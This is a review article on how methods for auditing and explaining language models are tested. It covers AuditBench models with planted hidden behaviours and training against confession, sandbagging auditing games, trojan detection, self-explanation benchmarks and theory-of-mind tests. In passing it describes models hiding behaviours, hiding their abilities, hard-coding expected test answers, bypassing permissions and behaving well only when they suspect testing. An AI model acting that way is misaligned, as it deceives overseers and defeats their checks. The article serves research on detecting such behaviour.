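Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. Their benchmark, AuditBench, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

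Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from transcripts of conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and two from documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many models then readily admitted the behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. The milder version of this training used conversations rewritten to remove the confession. The stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say.

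The agent could chat with a model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool had the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, while a second model wrote a varied set of texts for it to continue. This raised success to 58.0 per cent. When the agent had to write the texts itself, the tool made almost no difference.

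The value of tools that use a model's internals, such as sparse autoencoders, depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. The table compares the average success rate of five such tools with that of chat alone.

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 percentage points better |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
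| Transcripts | Milder | About the same |
| Transcripts | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The best tool's results varied even more. Text completion succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Because all four groups are the same size, the overall figure of 58.0 per cent implies an average of about 31 per cent on the models trained on transcripts. This may be because models trained on documents that describe their behaviour produce similar documents when given raw text to continue. A behaviour that arose by accident during ordinary training would have no such documents for the model to reproduce. On the models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

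Researchers who tested only the first group in the table would have concluded that looking inside a model helps auditors, while those who tested only the last would have concluded that it hinders them. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future model with a hidden behaviour, so they recommend testing tools on all the groups.

A poor result can also come from the agent rather than the method. One model had learned to pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about code and did not work out what the model was doing. In another case, adding an "honesty" direction to the activations often made models claim faults they didn't have. This misled the agents, and their success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

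### Decoys and clean models

A model with a behaviour hidden in it can still be an easy test case. Four features of a test rule out easy ways for a method to succeed.

| Feature of the test | What success could mean without it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour rarely appears in ordinary use | The auditor noticed it in conversation |
| The model doesn't admit to the behaviour | The auditor only had to ask |
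| Some models have decoys, which are odd but harmless habits | The method flags anything unusual |
| Some models are clean | The method flags every model |

AuditBench has only some of these features. Its models rarely admit to their planted behaviours, but a few show them in ordinary replies. With chat alone, for example, the agent detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Every model has a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses don't count against the agent as long as one of its ten guesses is right.

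Unless a tool is also tested on clean models, which have no hidden behaviour, we can't tell how far to trust its positive results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and a tool flags 90 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag 45 models correctly and 285 wrongly, so fewer than one in seven of the flagged models will have a hidden behaviour. A benchmark in which every model has a hidden behaviour would measure the 90 per cent rate but not the 30 per cent rate. InterpBench avoids this problem because the connections outside each circuit act as clean cases, and a method's score falls if it ranks them above connections in the circuit.

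Decoys can make false alarms much more common. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that hid their abilities, and benign models could have decoy behaviours. The auditors initially flagged all three benign models and classified only one of the five models correctly. They would have classified three correctly if they had flagged none.

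Tests of trojan detectors have included clean models for years. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes the usual task, in which entrants receive a set of clean and poisoned models and must predict whether a new model is clean. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran a long series of these competitions. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) took detectors from three image classification rounds and ran each one on the models from the other two rounds. Several detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the others. Some later entries from one team did better on the other rounds.

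The programme also found that models without a planted trojan may still have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in much the same way. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to rely on the grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. A detector that flags such a model may have found a real flaw, even though the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. AuditBench has a similar problem, because Llama already had some undesirable behaviours before the extra training. An agent that reports one of these gets no credit, even though the behaviour is real.

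### Are built-in mechanisms too easy to find?

The main objection to these tests is that a mechanism someone has deliberately put into a model may be simpler, or easier to separate from everything else, than one that develops naturally. Success on such a model might then not carry over. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide the most direct evidence for this. They studied 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, including 20 that they had trained to believe false facts, for example about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

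$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \left( h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i) \right).$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at position $j$ of text $x_i$, in the middle layer. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles texts about baking, this average should have been close to zero. But translating it into tokens gave results that included "Culinary". With a multiple of it added to its activations, the model wrote about baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

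An AI agent with access to these clues did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve on all of them by favouring baking-related text whatever the input. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Overfitting may also help explain why the AuditBench models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on transcripts. The documents all described the hidden behaviour, whereas half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations.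 But the two groups of models also differed in other ways, including the format of their training data.

Defenders of artificial models reply that a method's failure on them is still informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover the circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful explanations of the most advanced language models. They call this a worst-case analysis, but the argument depends on InterpBench's models being easier to explain than those language models. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar.

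This reply is convincing when the artificial model makes the task easier in every relevant way. The saliency methods were given inputs containing the trigger and still did little better than an edge detector, so there is little reason to trust them to find a subtler flaw. The reply is weaker if the way the model was built makes the task harder. A gradient method might fail on InterpBench models because their gradients are unusually small, yet work on a normally trained model. Casper and colleagues say that real flaws may be much harder to find than trojans, but they don't consider it clear that failing their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool.

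Researchers can test the objection for a particular tool by training the same behaviour into a second model, this time with unrelated text mixed into the training data. If the second model still shows the behaviour but the tool now fails on it, the tool was probably relying on traces of the narrow training.

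## Does an explanation predict how the model reacts to a changed prompt?

When nobody deliberately trained a behaviour into a model, researchers don't know the correct explanation for it in advance. They can still change the prompt and check whether an explanation helps someone predict how the behaviour will change. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite. The explanation is plausible and factually correct, but it leads the reader to predict the wrong answer.

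Chen and colleagues asked people to infer a model's answers to new yes/no questions from its explanations, skipping any question that an explanation didn't settle. For GPT-4, 81 to 84 per cent of the inferences were right. When a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, the figure fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so the measure can detect a badly wrong explanation. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to noticeably more accurate inferences. But nobody in the study made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell from the results how much the explanations helped.

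### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compare a predictor's accuracy with the explanation, $A_{\text{with}}$, to its accuracy without, $A_{\text{without}}$:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}} .$$

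The second version divides the gain by the largest gain possible. Suppose a researcher edits a prompt in 100 ways, and the model's answer changes for 20 of them. Someone without an explanation who always guesses "no change" is right 80 times. With an explanation, the same person spots 12 of the 20 changes and wrongly expects a change in 4 of the other 80 cases, which makes 88 right answers. In the second row of the table, the person spots the same share of changes and wrongly expects a change at the same rate, but half of the edits change the answer.

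| Edits that change the answer | Always guessing "no change" | With the explanation | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 80% | 88% | 8 points | 0.40 |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 77.5% | 27.5 points | 0.55 |

The explanation is equally good in both rows, but the first test provides little evidence of its quality. Most edits that leave an answer unchanged are easy cases, because nearly every explanation predicts that swapping one synonym for another won't change the answer. An unchanged answer is informative only if a plausible rival explanation predicted a change.

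### Can models explain themselves?

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models two-way choices, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to explain their answers. Five language models then predicted how each model would answer a changed prompt, with and without seeing its explanation. The changed prompts came from the same datasets as the originals and mostly differed from them in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0 to 81.4 per cent, a normalised gain of 0.28, or 28 per cent of the possible improvement.

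Most of this gain remains when a different model supplies the explanation. In a further test, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, so the substitutes kept roughly nine-tenths of it, and the other families lost less. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, though the results support only a small advantage.

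Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The swap was a hard case for the explanation because a model that avoided active measures would not swerve in either version, while one that preferred to spare women would swerve only in the second.

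Random variation also limits how well anyone can predict a model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same prompt can produce different answers and different explanations from run to run, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated that someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 0.78. The actual gain was 0.36, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

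In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", to people and language models, who then predicted its answer to an edited version, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. The size of the gain depended partly on the predictor, averaging about 31 points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which was already better at predicting without help.

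The language models in this study could decline to predict. On one type of question, the weaker one scored 40.5 per cent without an explanation. This is worse than guessing, which suggests that declining counted as an error. Some of the gain from explanations may therefore come from the models declining less often. Hong and Roth also propose that the most informative edits are those on which explanations help most. Choosing tests this way is risky because it favours edits on which explanations succeed and could hide those on which they mislead.

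### Hints and their limits

In many earlier tests of self-explanations, researchers planted a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint affected that answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. This method gives researchers only one known cause, which is always of a kind they chose.

Success with hints may not carry over to other causes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Hase and Potts that one method improved results by 35 points on hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models fall for such hints less often, which leaves fewer failures to study. An older benchmark, ALMANACS (2023), addressed a related problem by drawing its test questions from a different distribution than its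 training questions, so that a predictor could not rely on close matches between them.

### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues wanted behaviours whose causes nobody had chosen. In August 2026 they released CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that works in four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
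2. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes/no question that fixes what counts as the behaviour.
3. An AI agent proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. It collects 30 new responses after each edit, and another model applies the yes/no question to them.
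4. A language-model judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and low-scoring investigations are out.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually claimed that the range stopped at 9. The agent attributed the error to the parameter names, which suggest a maximum and a minimum.

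| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

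Renaming the parameters doesn't change the calculation, but the error nearly disappears, which is strong evidence that the names matter. "Upper" and "lower" are a useful close variant because they avoid the original words but still suggest limits. Showing the function alone tests the rival explanation that the surrounding code confused the model, and the result counts against it.

The request to look for bugs is harder to interpret. The agent used it to test whether Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, and rejected that idea because many errors remained. But the request halved the error rate. Perhaps it made the model check its answer more carefully, in which case the names are only part of the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues score predictors only on the measured results of the edits, and don't treat the agent's explanations as ground truth.

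In another investigation, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. The show was just as popular in both versions, so popularity can't explain the difference.

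### From experiments to a prediction task

To turn the experiments into a test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to about 13 points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drawback is that the test leaves out moderate effects, such as the effect of the request to look for bugs.

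They also balanced the true and false claims, then removed edits that changed several things at once or whose results did not recur. The final set for Gemma had 682 true claims and 612 false ones, so always guessing "no change" would score about 47 per cent. Each false claim came from a cause that the agent had thought worth testing, so many of the unchanged results are hard cases.

### Do tools that read activations help?

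Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether looking inside the model improves predictions. Every predictor saw the conversation and a claim. Some could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which produces a written description of an activation;
- a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

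The table shows the AUC for the Gemma claims, where guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

All nine scores with a tool are below the score for the conversation alone, although most differences are tiny. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output for Opus, the differences ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and none was distinguishable from zero. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either.

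The predictors did use the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict "no effect", which lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 per cent and raised it on false claims from 74 to 81 per cent. If four-fifths of the claims in the test had been false, the same rates would have raised overall accuracy from about 74 to 77 per cent, and the tool would have seemed useful only because "no effect" was usually the right answer.

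The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, without stating that the first caused the second. A language-model judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. Sometimes the output also suggested the wrong cause. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, after copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor expected that changing the default would make no difference.

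A tool's output can be correct and still produce no gain if the conversation already makes the cause obvious. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is somewhere in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. When researchers train a behaviour into a model, the training can leave traces that don't appear in the conversation, which may help explain why similar tools did better at finding those behaviours.

The result also has limited relevance to questions that prompt edits can't answer. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about CHIVE, one of the researchers calls CHIVE a fair test of the tools but not the strongest case for them. He expects the tools to be more useful when, for example, a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Checking this by editing the prompt would require writing a scenario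 realistic enough to remove the suspicion, which can be very hard.

That limit on the finding is reasonable, but it means this test doesn't support using the tools in the cases where people most need them. Anthropic uses such tools in its reports on new models, for instance to conclude that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it not seen doing so as legitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

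### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. They then tested whether each model could predict if removing a hint would change its answer. The training had not targeted hints. One test added the user's opinion to a story about a personal conflict, and the other added hints to exam questions. Each test had equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so the accuracies below can be calculated from the published rates of right and wrong "yes" answers.

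| Model and test | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Before training, the smaller model answered "yes" almost every time and the larger one usually answered "no". Correcting these biases could explain some of the improvement in accuracy. But AUC also rose, which a general shift towards "yes" or "no" would not cause. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus.

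The training doesn't seem to have given the models access to private knowledge of themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. This may be compatible with the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found, since the models that supplied the substitute explanations in their study hadn't been trained on such data. But another 2026 study did find a self-knowledge advantage when it tested the same two models on hints, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why.

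Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. After training, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Before training, the models' explanations did not improve predictions, unlike those in Mayne and colleagues' study. The difference may come from the tasks, since explaining a choice based on a short list of facts is probably easier than explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation.

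### Causes in the prompt and mechanisms in the model

CHIVE's explanations are about causes in the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude claims about the model's internal computation. At least two mechanisms would fit the results for randomNum. Gemma might infer the range from the parameter names without working it out. Or it might work out the right range, but a strong association with "max" and "min" then overrides it. Either mechanism would produce errors with the original names and correct answers with "a" and "b". Renaming the parameters is therefore a hard test of the claim that the names matter, but it can't distinguish between these mechanisms.

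An intervention inside the model might distinguish between these explanations. For example, a researcher could let the model process the function normally, then block information about the parameter names just before the model states the range. This should make the error less common if the model has already worked out the right range, but it should not produce the right answer if the model relies only on the names.

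## How are claims about what a model can do put to the test?

Whether Gemma can work out the range of a random-number function is a question about a capability, so a tester can try functions with other names, numbers and layouts without knowing which mechanism produces the model's errors. The tester has to choose these variations carefully, because a model can pass the standard items without having the ability the test is named after. A good example is the argument over theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe.

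### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. A child who says that Sam expects chocolate has kept Sam's belief separate from the truth. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The correct answer is that John will look for the cat in the basket.

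Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 theory-of-mind tasks. A November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 solved 90 per cent, and GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 95 per cent. He suggested that something like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested the rival account that the model had learned how such stories usually end. He altered the stories so that the two accounts predicted different answers. The last column shows the probability that GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate".

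| Story | If the model tracks beliefs | If it matches familiar stories | GPT-3.5 says "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | No reason to say chocolate | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that it holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate | 87% |

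The original story is an easy case, because both accounts predict "chocolate". The altered stories favour the second account. The one in which Sam cannot read is a weaker test than the others, because the prompt forces the model to name some contents and Sam has no way of knowing them. Four alterations of the cat story had similar results. In one, Ullman asked where Mark, who had just put the cat in the box, thinks it is. The model gave "basket" a probability of 99 per cent. This question adds almost nothing to the original story, so extra complexity can't easily explain the model's failure.

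The results were less clear when he asked about Sam's belief indirectly. With the transparent bag, the model completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" 58 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate", apparently because the prompt contained an extra space. An answer that changes with an extra space is weak evidence for either account, but the answers to the direct questions supported the same account in all eight stories.

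Eight stories chosen by hand don't show how often a model fails, and Ullman argues that they don't need to. If a machine answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't call it 99 per cent successful at multiplication, because it may have memorised the small products. But the kind of mistake matters. Someone who can multiply might answer 55,583 instead of 55,593 after a carrying error, and we wouldn't conclude that they had only memorised their times tables.

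### Harder stories and a stricter score

Kosinski then responded to criticism by revising the tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. He added three control stories to each false-belief story, each altered just enough to make the character's belief true. The table shows what three accounts predict for Sam's belief in one task and how often ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) gave the answer that belief tracking predicts.

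| Story | Tracks beliefs | Repeats the label | Assumes that Sam is wrong | ChatGPT-4 agrees with belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate | 100% |
| Sam looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate | 88.5% |
| The label correctly says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Not popcorn | 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate | 99.6% |

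He also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, and asked each time about both the real contents and Sam's belief. A model had to get all 16 answers right to solve the task. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and ChatGPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which matched six-year-olds in past studies. The version published in 2024 gives the same figures.

Part of the fall from 90 to 20 per cent comes from the scoring, which counts a task as solved only if all 16 answers are right. If a model's answers were independent and each had a 90.4 per cent chance of being right, it would solve $0.904^{16} \approx 20$ per cent of the tasks. To solve 75 per cent, it would need to be right about 98.2 per cent of the time. Real answers within a task are not independent, so these figures are rough guides to accuracy on single questions.

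Kosinski's story about the cousin resembles Ullman's story about the friend, except that the cousin calls after Sam reads the label, while the friend speaks before. A model that relies on whatever Sam heard or read last would pass Kosinski's version and fail Ullman's. This shortcut can't fully explain ChatGPT-4's answers, because in the story where Sam looks inside, the label comes last and the model's answer was usually still "popcorn". ChatGPT-4 was least consistent on this control.

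The stories are unlikely to have leaked into the training data, because a research assistant wrote them in August 2021 and the models' data ended that September. But a model could still have learned the plot from other stories. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that researchers have mostly attributed models' success on the traditional tests to such exposure. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, praise the control stories but ask for tests of other explanations, such as associative learning. They compare this to research on animals, where evidence for theory of mind has built up as scientists ruled out simpler explanations.

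### Ten ways to alter a story

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) made these alterations systematically. They wrote seven basic scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, five from Ullman and five new. With control questions in Kosinski's style, the test had 1,088 questions. They tested six open models released in 2023 and 2024, first asking for a direct answer and then for the character's belief after every sentence. The table gives average accuracy for some of the alterations.

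| Alteration | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Question about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| A known trickster gives false information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Character cannot interpret the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Belief follows from known likes and dislikes | 37.6% | 25.5% |

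In an example of the last kind, Esther shakes a present from her parents and can tell it holds something like truffles or licorice. She has told her parents that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys, so she should expect truffles, but the box contains licorice. The models did worse on these stories when they worked step by step. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a model may give less weight to a crucial early detail after writing out many intermediate steps.

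The models averaged 38.9 per cent on the transparent container task, with individual scores ranging from 7.1 to 69.2 per cent. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would score 100 per cent, and one that always gave the familiar answer would score zero, so neither simple account fits the results as a whole. Mixtral's score, the lowest, looks like matching familiar stories.

The scores for single models are less certain than they look because, judging by the percentages, each rests on only about 8 to 14 questions. Nickel and colleagues say a model has "limited" robustness if it gets more than half of the questions right for at least five of the ten alterations. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would meet that standard roughly a third of the time. Nickel and colleagues also report that only Llama 3 and DBRX met it with direct answers, but in their own table Llama 2 exceeds 50 per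 cent on five alterations and Llama 3 on only four. The averages over six models are better evidence that altered stories were harder.

The study left out models trained to reason before answering, because researchers can't easily control the form of their reasoning. We can't tell from its results how those models, or the leading models of 2026, perform. It also has no new human scores for the altered stories, so we don't know how many people would find some of them confusing.

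### Which ability failed?

A model that gets Ullman's story about the transparent bag wrong may be bad at tracking beliefs, or it may fail to infer that Sam can see the popcorn. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later finding that stating such facts outright resolves many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

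If a model fails a theory-of-mind test but answers correctly when the story includes "Sam recognises the popcorn", the failure is weaker evidence that it has no theory of mind, because the model can use a fact about what Sam knows. But the extra sentence also mentions popcorn right next to Sam, which makes the test easier to pass by other means. A good follow-up would instead add a sentence such as "Sam's brother recognises the popcorn", which also mentions popcorn but gives no information about Sam's belief.

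It is also debatable whether recognizing that people can see through clear plastic is a separate skill from theory of mind. Ullman counts perceptual access, meaning what a person can see, as part of theory of mind, and young children understand it. On that view, Pi and colleagues have shown which part of the ability was missing. Someone who defines theory of mind more narrowly could say that the models had the ability but lacked the information that people can see into a clear bag.

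### The same sum in base nine

Other tests keep the procedure but change a convention, such as the number base used in addition. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 37 and 25, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, write 3 and carry one nine, which gives 63 instead of the base-ten answer, 62. A person who understands carrying can do both, though more slowly in base nine. A model that relies on memorised sums or on habit should keep answering 62.

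Some base-nine sums are easy cases because they have the same written answer in base ten. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both bases, because nothing carries. If the digits are random, this happens in about 24 per cent of sums of two two-digit numbers. A model that ignored the instruction to use base nine and added perfectly in base ten would therefore score about 24 per cent, so a score of 30 per cent would be much weaker evidence of skill in base nine than it seems.

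In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and others tested models on altered versions of familiar tasks. According to MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024), models such as GPT-4 did well at arithmetic in base ten but much worse in other bases. They also did no better than guessing when asked whether moves were legal in chess games with slightly altered starting positions. The researchers concluded that much of the models' success on standard tasks came from overfitting or memorisation.

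These results are for models from 2023, and the drop has two possible explanations. The models may have had no general method for adding, or they may have had one but reverted to base ten. The mistakes can help distinguish these. If nearly all the wrong answers would be correct in base ten, the model is reverting to it. If they are wrong in both bases, the model is also failing at the addition itself. Asking the model a few simple questions about the new convention first would also show whether it had understood the instruction.

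### Languages that nobody has written

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, went further by using invented languages with no familiar version that models could rely on. They described each language to the models but gave no example of a correct answer. They wanted to test a strong version of the memorisation account, the claim that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a language model writes.

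One task used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The researchers asked the model for an ordinary story, an ordinary story after showing it the pairs, and a story in a language built from the pairs. If models only echo what is in the prompt, the last two stories should contain similar shares of rare pairs. The table gives the median share over 50 runs, after the researchers cleaned the outputs.

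| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs shown, English requested | Pairs used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Showing the model the pairs had a small effect, and telling it to use them had a very large one. Llama 3, which had no training in following instructions, barely used them in either condition. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the instruction.

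The translation tasks are harder to pass by accident. In one of them, the first language marks the past with the ending -qw, the present with -jx and the future with -kz. The second language uses -jx for the past, -kz for the present and -qw for the future. A model that copied the ending from "she walked" would therefore produce "she will walk". All the models came closer to the right answers than random strings did, and some outputs matched exactly.

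A second translation task required answers made of symbols that did not appear in the prompt. The median similarity to the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama 3. Searches of eight large collections of training text found no sign that the tasks had leaked.

A model that can only repeat surface patterns is very unlikely to produce an exact translation under about 15 new rules, so even a few successes are strong evidence that a model can do more than that. Zimmerman and colleagues needed only to show that such successes exist. Their results don't show that models follow new rules reliably, and the weak scores on the second translation suggest that in 2026 some widely used older models still didn't. The results also don't show that a model that can follow new rules will do so when a familiar pattern is available.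 The same model may reason its way through an invented grammar and still answer a popcorn story by repeating a familiar pattern.

### The puzzle dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which tested models that write out long working before they answer. The researchers used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. Near that point they also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The researchers saw these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

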